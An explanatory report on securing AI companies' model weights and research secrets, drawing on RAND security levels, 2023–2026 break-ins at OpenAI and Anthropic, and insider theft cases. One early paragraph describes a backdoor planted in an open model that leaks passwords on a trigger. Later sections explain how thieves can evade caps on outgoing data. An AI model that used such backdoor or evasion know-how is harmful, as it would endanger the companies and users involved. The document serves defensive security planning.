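The start-up's most valuable asset is the patients' letters. A leak would cost it about $4 million in compensation and lost contracts, and the founders put the chance at 10% a year, so the expected annual loss is $400,000. If a competitor stole its adapted model, the start-up would lose $300,000 in business. With a 5% chance of theft each year, the expected annual loss is $15,000. The start-up can spend $80,000 a year on hardware login keys, encryption and monitoring, which would halve the risk to the letters and reduce the expected loss by $200,000 a year. A shielded room for the adapted model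 could save at most $15,000 a year.

The start-up needs to know that its copy of the underlying open model is genuine, though there is no point in hiding the model, since any thief can download it. ProjectDiscovery, a security firm, used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open model, which then leaked a project's passwords when it met a trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to check a cryptographic signature that proves the file is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the company should record this as an open risk. Testing the model's behaviour cannot replace the signature check, because a backdoor can stay inactive throughout the tests.

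The frontier developer's most valuable asset is the weights of its unreleased model. As in the Gordon-Loeb example, the developer has a 20% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. An isolated site would cost $500 million and reduce the chance of theft to 14%, which would cut the expected loss by $600 million. The site is therefore worth building even without counting the harm a thief could do to others with a model that finds software flaws.

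| | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable asset | Patients' letters | Weights of the unreleased model |
| Likely attackers | Opportunistic criminals, departing staff | States, criminal gangs, insiders |
| Largest expected loss | $400,000 | $2 billion |
| Target | SL2, with a few SL3 measures against insiders | SL3 now, SL4 for the next model |
| First measures | Signature checks, login keys, encryption, backups | Fewer copies, fewer people with access, a restricted interface, the isolated site |
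| Who approves | The founders | The board |

The start-up doesn't need a security department to do this. Ordinary cloud providers offer basic controls such as encrypting its adapted weights and limiting access by role, both of which RAND recommends. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a questionnaire that suggests controls based on the user's answers. The frontier developer has a harder job because its measures affect one another. For example, reducing the number of people with access will annoy researchers unless the restricted interface is ready first.

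Both companies will need to review their decisions before long. If the start-up wins a government contract, it may attract spies who had no interest in clinic letters. *Manage risk and threats* describes how a small British communications company with sensitive government work responded when a foreign investor approached it. Before selling part of itself, the company separated its most sensitive projects, set up systems to audit access to them, and limited access to people who needed it and had passed security checks. It also made one board member responsible for the risks of the deal. The start-up could take all these steps cheaply if it acted before the sale.

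A decision to publish the weights would be the biggest change for the frontier developer. The developer should then move the money it spends on guarding that model to protecting unreleased models, research methods and customers' data. If it is likely to publish, it should decide before paying for the isolated site.

### How far to trust the levels

The specialists agreed much more about what was feasible for ordinary attackers (OC1 to OC3) than for OC4 and OC5, and they largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores are also based on a victim with basic security, which describes the start-up better than the frontier developer. The method is therefore most reliable for the start-up, which has the least to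 lose.

RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because many of the national security specialists it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim. It is plausible, since the best spies are the least likely to be caught, but people could easily use the same argument to justify almost any amount of spending.

The second study has a different weakness. Only one of the twenty participants that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted had expertise in AI research, while most of the others specialised in some branch of security. They were well qualified to judge whether an attack would work, but less qualified to judge how badly a travel ban or a locked compartment would disrupt a research team.

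The scores can also go out of date, as RAND warned in 2024. Its list of vectors included weaknesses in encryption. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though Daily Sabah reports that officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. A gang may be able to carry out an attack that only a state could manage a few years earlier, in 2024. The definitions of the classes can also go out of date, because they are based on numbers of people and dollars, and better AI tools let each person and dollar do more.

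The levels are benchmarks that RAND offers as information for security teams. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and accepts that a company may get the same protection from a different set of measures. Its experts also disagreed about exactly what belongs in SL3. Two competent assessors could therefore assign the same company different levels. An investor who hears that a company is "at SL3" should ask who made the assessment, when, and whether it covered every place where the company keeps its weights.

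### Whether the cost to research is worth paying

The first two insight levels hardly slow anyone down. ISL3 is a noticeable burden, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that defence contractors and other regulated firms already work in much the same way. ISL4 and ISL5 would change what it is like to work at an AI company.

Suppose strict separation slows the company's research by 10%, so that after a year it is about five weeks further behind than it otherwise would be. If the company leads its closest rival by six months and a theft would erase that lead, then by this rough calculation separation is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by about 20 percentage points. If the slowdown is only 2%, a reduction of about four points is enough.

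The first argument for bearing the cost is that this calculation omits the harm to people outside the company. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. If every company had to follow the same rules, a careful one would lose less ground to its domestic rivals. A well-designed interface to the weights also avoids some of the cost.

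The case against is strongest for methods and know-how. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartments prevent this. They would hinder the company's research every day, even when the secret they guard is short-lived. If the sceptics are right about OC5, a determined state could still steal the secret despite all these restrictions. Meanwhile, companies abroad, not bound by domestic rules, could catch up without stealing anything.

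According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, even the specialists who worried about the expense mostly accepted that the threat was real. The disagreement was over whether a given secret was worth the trouble of protecting. The weights of a model that could do serious harm if stolen probably are, because a company can guard a few servers without changing how everyone works. Among algorithmic insights, ISL4 makes sense only for the few that are dangerous or likely to stay valuable for years, and only if the company can limit them to a small number of people.

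A company deciding this also needs to know whether a capable state is trying to steal from it, and governments are much better placed to find out. Rosen argued that AI companies need access to classified threat assessments. With that information, a company could justify disrupting its researchers' work if it faced an OC5 operation, and avoid the disruption if it faced only criminals.

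## Break-ins and penetration tests: choosing cyber safeguards

Outsiders got into internal systems at OpenAI in 2023 and 2026, and at Anthropic in 2026. They reached staff messages, business records and source code, but there is no public evidence that they reached model weights. The 2023 intruder stole information. The two groups in 2026 were security researchers working under bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for what they find. Their work was close to a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into an organisation to find weaknesses.

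### The 2023 theft from OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to two unnamed people cited in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also believed that the culprit was a private person, and knew of no link to another country's government.

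Outsiders can't assess that belief, because OpenAI did not ask law enforcement to investigate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it.

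Accounts also differ on what the hacker took. According to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, the hacker took details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker saw only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. Both could be true if staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's code, July 2026

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity start-up, found a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum. They used the flaw to obtain login tokens, which keep users signed in. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could use an employee's account to read files in the "monorepo", a large store of OpenAI's code.

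According to *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint, people familiar with OpenAI's systems say the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets. They do not think it contains model weights.

The researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file to prove they had access, and stopped there. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they say they neither studied nor downloaded the code, and that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about the private code and changes to it. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from the parties involved.

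The break-in took little time or money. Hacktron says an AI agent spent a few days on it and people spent a few hours. It was part of a two-month project in which three researchers also found flaws in Slack, Zoom and Meta's systems. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* puts the project's total AI bill at less than $3,000. Excluding wages, that is well within the $10,000 that RAND allows for OC2, the professional looking for easy targets.

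The researchers had the advantage of a version of Claude that Anthropic makes available only to qualified security specialists. However, the security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals can buy access to such accounts for as little as $800.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software, October 2026

Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic in early October 2026 that it had entered the company's internal systems. Its researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then targeted software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and administration, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours.

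TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, reports that Anthropic also switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic also informed federal officials.

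The two companies disagree about how serious the break-in was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Cathedral sells cyber security to US government agencies and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

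How much Anthropic lost depends largely on what its staff had written on Slack, and neither company has published those messages. An Anthropic developer had publicly resigned in September over the use of ordinary messaging tools for critical work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*.

Anthropic had also exposed its own files earlier that year, with no intruder involved. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how a badly configured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March. Five days later, a routine update accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

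### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Employees had complained about OpenAI's widely readable code long before Hacktron got into it. Five people told Reuters that some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Reuters published the account in November 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed finding a recording device in an executive conference room.

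The main complaint was that anybody with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The monorepo's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. Three of the people added that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which researchers often modified without anyone testing the changes for security problems.

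OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only some of its code and no model weights. It said it has restricted access to sensitive work, now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in security. It had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work that summer. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

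OpenAI's reply and the main complaint can both be true, because a company can restrict access to much of its most sensitive work and still leave valuable methods where most engineers can read them. Hacktron's break-in supports the complaint about readable code. The claim that leaders put speed first depends mostly on unnamed people, though Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar argument under his own name. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing, from an employee's perspective, the loss from delay that the economic models include.

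Some of the openness was deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them have ideas.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful test proves that a particular team could exploit a weakness, but not how far a hostile intruder would have gone. Hacktron stopped once it realised it could reach sensitive data, and Cathedral says it limited what it looked at. Neither group is known to have tried to take model weights, so their break-ins are poor evidence that the weights were safe.

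A penetration test that finds no way in proves much less than one that succeeds. Hacktron's first attempts, with Claude Opus 4.8, did not work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Hacktron had a working attack. If it had given up a day earlier, or if Cathedral had stopped after its first few days, OpenAI and Anthropic might have found the result reassuring.

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its systems contain a serious weakness, and that a two-week test would have a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If the testers find nothing, the chance of a weakness falls only to 74%. (These figures are invented.) A longer test by better-equipped people that also found nothing would lower it further, but that estimate would hold only until the company installed new software or attackers got a better model.

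Reports of blocked attacks are similarly limited, because a company can only report attacks it has noticed. In 2024 OpenAI said that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI staff. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI found that its existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts. This is some evidence that those controls worked against one campaign.

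In December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and the 2026 break-ins did not change that. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft may go unnoticed, and a company that notices one may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about its stolen messages.

### Safeguards for weights and what they cost researchers

The leading developers agree on many basic safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew on its members' practices for its *Issue Brief*, which recommends encrypting weights, restricting access, logging activity and running penetration tests. The brief does not mention confidential computing or limits on outgoing data, both of which RAND recommends for protecting weights.

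A company with fewer copies of its weights has fewer places to guard. RAND's list of controls includes a central inventory of models, storage on secure servers instead of local devices, and separation of the systems that process weights from the rest of the network. With these controls, researchers can't copy a model to whichever machine is free, and they may have to wait for an approved one. RAND also recommends regular backups, but these are extra copies that a thief could find, so the company should list them in the inventory and protect them as strictly as the originals.

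Narrow access means that people and programs can reach only what their work requires. For the most sensitive operations, the Forum recommends requiring at least two administrators to act together, so that a thief cannot succeed by bribing or deceiving only one. These limits make researchers wait for access. If 200 researchers each lose half an hour a week to access requests, the company loses 100 hours a week, or the work of two and a half full-time people. Restricting code may waste more time than that, because researchers who can't see each other's work may solve the same problem twice.

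The company also has to limit what each login can access. A pass for a public forum should not have worked on an employee's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI has since narrowed what those passes can do. The Forum advises companies to avoid long-lasting credentials and to check the user's identity and device, even when a request comes from inside the network. For researchers, this mostly means signing in more often.

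Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the machine may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before the chip receives the key, it has to provide signed proof that it is running approved software. However, engineers cannot freely inspect a running model or change its software on the spot, which makes faults harder to find. Confidential computing also does not protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder export them.

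Supplier checks matter because both Hacktron and Cathedral got in through software that another company had made. Before connecting a new tool, the security team can ask how its maker handles flaws, restrict what the tool can read and make sure that staff can disconnect it quickly. These checks may make researchers wait weeks for a tool they could otherwise install in minutes. After a supplier repairs a flaw, somebody also has to test the repair. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security praised Anthropic's response but told TechRadar that the real measure was independent verification that the attack paths were closed.

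Logs record who opened or copied what. They help a company catch an intruder in the act or, failing that, work out later what happened. The Forum recommends compromise assessments, in which independent reviewers look for traces of unnoticed break-ins. These reviews depend on logs that go back far enough and that the intruder could not erase. Logging barely slows researchers down, but it lets their employer watch them closely, and somebody has to investigate the false alarms.

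### Slowing a theft with a cap on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works because a model's weights are enormous and its written answers are small. A large model has trillions of weights. Suppose a model has two trillion, each taking up one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to copy it is:

time = size of file / speed of transfer

At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, this comes to 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A megabit is a thousandth of a gigabit. The last column of the table is based on an invented 10% chance that the company's monitoring catches the transfer each day it continues.

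| Cap on outgoing data, per second | Time to copy the weights | Chance of catching the thief in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 2% |
| 100 megabits | 1.9 days | 18% |
| 10 megabits | 18.5 days | 86% |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | Almost 100% |

The cap is therefore most useful together with monitoring. If nobody is watching, a patient thief still gets the whole file.

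A company can still serve customers under a low cap. A token of text takes up about 32 bits, so a site that produces 250,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 8 megabits a second, before counting technical overhead. Under a cap of 10 megabits a second, a thief who did not want to disrupt the service could use only the remaining 2 and would need about 93 days to finish the theft. A site that sends out images or video needs a much higher cap, which gives less protection.

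The cap also slows researchers who need to move a model. Sending the same 2 terabytes to another data centre would take 18.5 days, so the company needs a separate, faster channel with its own approvals, and thieves will try to use that channel too. The cap does not affect incoming training data.

A thief can shorten the wait in several ways. Compressing the file to half its size, which somewhat lowers the model's quality, cuts the time from 18.5 days to about nine. If three sites hold the weights and each has its own 10-megabit cap, a thief inside all three can take a third of the file from each and finish in about six days, which is another reason to keep few copies. An intruder who controls the software that enforces the cap can raise it, so RAND's SL4 puts the limit in hardware. Someone who walks out with a storage drive containing the weights avoids the cap.

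The cap also does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. Fifty thousand lines of code might take up 2 megabytes, which would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second cap in less than two seconds. The cap would not have prevented any of the three break-ins, in which the intruders reached messages, business records and code. A better first step against such intrusions is to limit what a forum login or a sales tool can open, because that hardly affects research. Deciding which researchers may read each other's code and discussions is harder, because restrictions would slow down the people who produce the insights.

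## Insider cases: choosing personnel safeguards

Hacktron and Cathedral had to find a way into OpenAI and Anthropic, but an employee already has one. Three recent cases at AI companies involve engineers whose jobs gave them access to code, documents or offices. A court has convicted only one of the engineers, Linwei Ding of Google, so much of what is known about the other two comes from their accusers.

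### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from his work laptop to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The trade secrets among them described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights. Meanwhile, he took a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then founded another, without telling Google about either.

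In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires a link to a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the judge found enough evidence that Ding took the files but too little that he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge sentenced him to a year minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

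The two sides still disagree about how much he stole. In a filing summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the defence says the jury did not find 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets proven, which leaves 15. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, according to The Wire China's report on the trial.

Google had several chances to catch Ding. Its security staff testified that its software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Ding had pasted text into a notes application and converted the notes to PDFs, which removed the author names and folder locations that a monitoring tool relied on. In early December 2023, Google noticed him uploading 66 files. An investigator called him, accepted his assurance that he was not looking for another job, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential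 files, and closed the case.

Ding took that call in China at one in the morning. An intern was scanning Ding's badge in California that week to make him appear to be at the office. The indictment describes an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and computer are in different places, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy.

Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google that Ding had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within an hour and found the earlier uploads in his history. Google did not lock his laptop until the next morning, after he had deleted thousands of PDFs from it. The FBI searched his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

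Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal storage would probably have stopped this method of copying. Narrower access would have left him less to copy, though it is unclear how much less. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. But his lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

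The easiest step Google missed was searching his upload history before it closed the case on 8 December. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so a search on the 8th would have been in time to prevent this. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months to discover it, and might have taken longer to catch a better-organised thief.

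### Xuechen Li and xAI

Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and worked across all of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of taking trade secrets with him when he left, and gives these dates:

- 25 July 2025: Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. The same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares.
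- 28 July: he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.
- 1 August: on his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned everything.
- 11 August: xAI found the copying in a routine review of its security logs.

The company also alleges that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and admitted deleting logs and renaming files to hide it. At a hearing in September 2025, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. The lawsuit and an FBI investigation were continuing in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

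If xAI's account is correct, its software recorded the copying, but nobody looked at the record for 17 days. Reviewing the logs on the day he resigned could have revealed the copying while he still worked there. Requiring approval for large uploads might have prevented it.

xAI says the signed certificate persuaded it to let Li leave without investigating further. Google had closed its first inquiry into Ding after he signed a similar statement. Someone who is willing to steal files is usually willing to sign a form, so the signature is mainly useful later, in court.

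Legal action after the event gave xAI only part of what it wanted. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes a court order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI also sued OpenAI, but could not argue that OpenAI had used what Li allegedly took, because he had never started work there. In June 2026, a judge dismissed that suit for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again.

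Even a stronger case might have failed. Beck Reed Riden points out that because developers cannot fully explain how their models work, a victim may be unable to show that stolen code contributed to a rival's product. Prevention is therefore more valuable to an AI company than to a firm that can trace its stolen customer list to a competitor's sales calls.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 a team sweeping an executive conference room at OpenAI for hidden devices found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television. The FBI alleges that an engineer on the product team had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. A judge has ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

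The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that investigators say they found a similar device in the engineer's bag, and that he used an AI assistant for about a month, ending on 16 September, to find out about meeting rooms and their calendars. Security cameras also showed him near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI says it has evidence that he planned to hide more devices, but has found no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

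If the allegations are true, OpenAI had a chance to stop him during the month of questions, before he installed anything. But an alert for every question about meeting rooms would be useless, because many honest employees ask about them. OpenAI could more easily have hidden the executives' calendars from staff who had no reason to book their rooms.

OpenAI also had to decide how quickly to remove a suspect's access. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that the company restricted his access in stages and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, to avoid disrupting the investigation. Cutting him off at once might have warned him. The slower approach left a suspected spy with some access for longer, so it makes sense only if the company can monitor how he uses it.

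### How personnel safeguards work

A company cannot investigate every employee closely, so it must decide which jobs justify the effort. For each role it can ask what someone could copy, damage or overhear, and how much harm that would do to the company and to others. It should also ask whether they could act alone and how soon anybody would notice. Contractors, cleaners and systems administrators need the same assessment as researchers. The company has to repeat the assessment when a job changes, because access tends to grow.

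Pre-employment screening verifies applicants' identities and work histories and checks for undisclosed conflicts of interest, but it can't detect problems that develop after hiring. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and screening in 2019 might have found nothing suspicious. Staff in sensitive roles therefore need further checks during employment, covering outside jobs, financial trouble and pressure from other people. These checks work better if employees in trouble can ask for help without automatically losing their jobs.

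Narrow access and compartments limit the damage a dishonest employee can do if screening misses them. They also protect honest employees, because there is less reason to bribe or threaten someone who cannot open sensitive files.

Requiring two people's approval forces a thief to find an accomplice. If, to take invented figures, one employee in 1,000 would help steal the weights, the chance that two employees picked at random both would is one in a million. The real chance is higher, because thieves choose their accomplices and busy colleagues approve requests without reading them. A second approval gives very little protection in an office where people treat it as a favour. The intern who scanned Ding's badge testified that colleagues often scanned badges for each other after Google tightened its rules on office attendance.

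Behavioural monitoring looks for unusual activity, such as large downloads at night. Most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are stealing, and its software flags four of the five along with 2% of everyone else. It flags about 104 people, of whom about 100 have done nothing wrong. After an alert, the company should therefore check the records discreetly before anyone confronts the employee. Google did this in the wrong order with Ding, questioning him first and searching his history only after the tip.

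Training mostly reduces carelessness. Google and xAI both say they trained all their staff in security, but this did not stop Ding. Training can still help colleagues, since an intern who knew why badges matter might have refused to scan one or reported the request.

Exit procedures should start when an employee resigns, or earlier if the company knows they are about to leave. Security staff review what the employee has recently copied, limit their access to what the handover requires, and collect their devices. On the last day, security staff close all of the employee's accounts, including those on outside services that the company's main login does not control.

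### A researcher and a salesperson

Suppose a frontier developer employs 50 researchers who can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and a sales team whose members can each copy a customer list. All figures here are invented. Losing the weights would cost the company $10 billion, and losing the list would cost $2 million. Each year, a given researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights, willingly or under threat, and a given salesperson has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to take the list to a new employer. Half of all attempts succeed.

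The expected loss is:

Researcher: 1/10,000 × 1/2 × $10 billion = $500,000 a year

Salesperson: 1/100 × 1/2 × $2 million = $10,000 a year

Although the salesperson is 100 times more likely to steal something, the expected loss from the researcher's role is 50 times as large. The company therefore has good reason to watch the researcher more closely without trusting the researcher any less.

Suppose strict safeguards cost $60,000 a year per person, mostly in lost working time, and reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to 10%. They would save $400,000 per researcher but only $8,000 per salesperson, so the company should choose something cheaper for the sales team. If basic controls cost $1,000 a year per salesperson and halve the risk, they would save $5,000.

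| Safeguard | Researcher with weight access | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Identity, work history, outside interests, finances | Identity and references |
| During employment | Yearly review, and another when access grows | Review if the role changes |
| Access | Weights through a restricted interface | Own customers only |
| Compartments | One project at a time | No research channels or code |
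| Two people | Any copy or transfer of weights | Export of the whole customer list |
| Monitoring | Detailed logs that somebody reads | Alert for bulk downloads |
| Training | Bribery, coercion and approaches by spies | Fake emails and careless sharing |
| Leaving | Log review and reduced access on resignation | Accounts closed on the last day |

The interface matters more than anything else in the table. If 40 of the 50 researchers can do their work without being able to copy the weights, the expected loss from the group falls from $25 million to $5 million before the company screens anyone. The company can then apply the strict safeguards to only the other ten, for $600,000 a year instead of $3 million.

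The estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of an attempt is the least reliable number in the calculation. The strict safeguards are worth their cost if the chance is above about 1 in 67,000, and no company knows the chance that precisely. Counting harm to people outside the company would justify the safeguards at a much lower probability.

An employee's job title also may not show how much sensitive information they can reach. Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messages through ordinary business software. If a salesperson's login gives access to channels where researchers discuss unreleased models, the company has to either close off those channels, which is preferable, or treat the sales job as sensitive.

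### What studies of insiders measure

Research from other industries gives some idea of which safeguards matter. *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, examined 49 cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems. In those cases, 59% of the insiders were former employees or contractors, which is a strong argument for closing accounts promptly. The Ponemon Institute's *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report*, sponsored by a firm that sells insider-risk software, covered 7,868 incidents and attributed 55% of them to negligence. Companies took an average of 81 days to contain an incident.

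Neither study measures how often employees in general cause harm, because CERT started from known attacks and Ponemon surveyed organisations that had already had an incident. Both also mostly cover ordinary business systems, where a company can often restore the data or pay for the damage, whereas an AI company cannot make its weights secret again once they have leaked.

Detected cases are a biased sample because careless insiders are easier to catch. For example, 100 departing engineers might copy files in bulk while 100 other employees quietly pass secrets to a foreign intelligence service. If companies caught 80% of the engineers and 5% of the spies, the public record would contain 80 engineers and five spies. Departing engineers would make up 94% of the recorded cases but only half of the actual ones.

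The three AI cases show how particular safeguards fail, but they are also a poor guide to how common insider theft is or who commits it. Ding advertised himself on a stage in Beijing, and Li allegedly uploaded files from a laptop that his employer was logging, whereas a researcher who memorised one valuable idea and described it over dinner would leave no log. Many companies also settle privately, so the cases that reach court are probably those with the best evidence or an employer willing to accept publicity.

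### Openness, privacy and the law

An open research culture helps researchers have ideas, but leaving documents widely readable creates a legal risk as well as a security risk. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken such measures, citing the number of people who could open its documents. The jury still convicted him, but a smaller company with looser safeguards might lose such a case.

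Monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy. After accusing Li, xAI obtained his written permission for investigators to copy everything on his devices and in his accounts, including personal data. That may be reasonable when a company has strong evidence of theft, but it would be excessive as a routine condition of leaving. Staff are more likely to accept monitoring if they know about it, it covers only company devices, and few people can read the results.

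Employment law limits what a company can do about people who leave for a rival. Beck Reed Riden explains that California courts will not assume that an employee will inevitably use a former employer's secrets in a similar new job. The former employer has to show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used them. Since a company can seldom stop employees from joining a rival, it has to control what they take with them.

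### Suspicion by nationality

Governments and companies have publicly stressed the nationality of the accused. xAI's complaint describes Li as a Chinese national, and the US attorney general called the recording device an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal from OpenAI. Some foreign governments do recruit or pressure their citizens abroad, and the FBI has warned that Chinese talent programmes encourage the theft of technology, so a company would be careless to ignore this risk.

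Screening by nationality is still a poor safeguard. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from excluding people from jobs because of their nationality. Policy researchers warned that barring foreign talent could seriously slow American AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best people despite the risks.

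Nationality is also weak evidence about any one person. Nearly all foreign employees are honest, so a rule based on nationality would falsely accuse far more people than it caught, and it would miss every thief with an American passport. The US government's China Initiative, which was similar, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin before the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Even though Ding had a Chinese start-up and had applied to a Chinese talent programme, the judge in his case found too little evidence that he intended to help the Chinese government.

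A company can apply the controls that might have stopped Ding regardless of where an employee was born. It can ban everyone from uploading to personal storage, and it can ask everyone in the same role about second jobs or threats against relatives.

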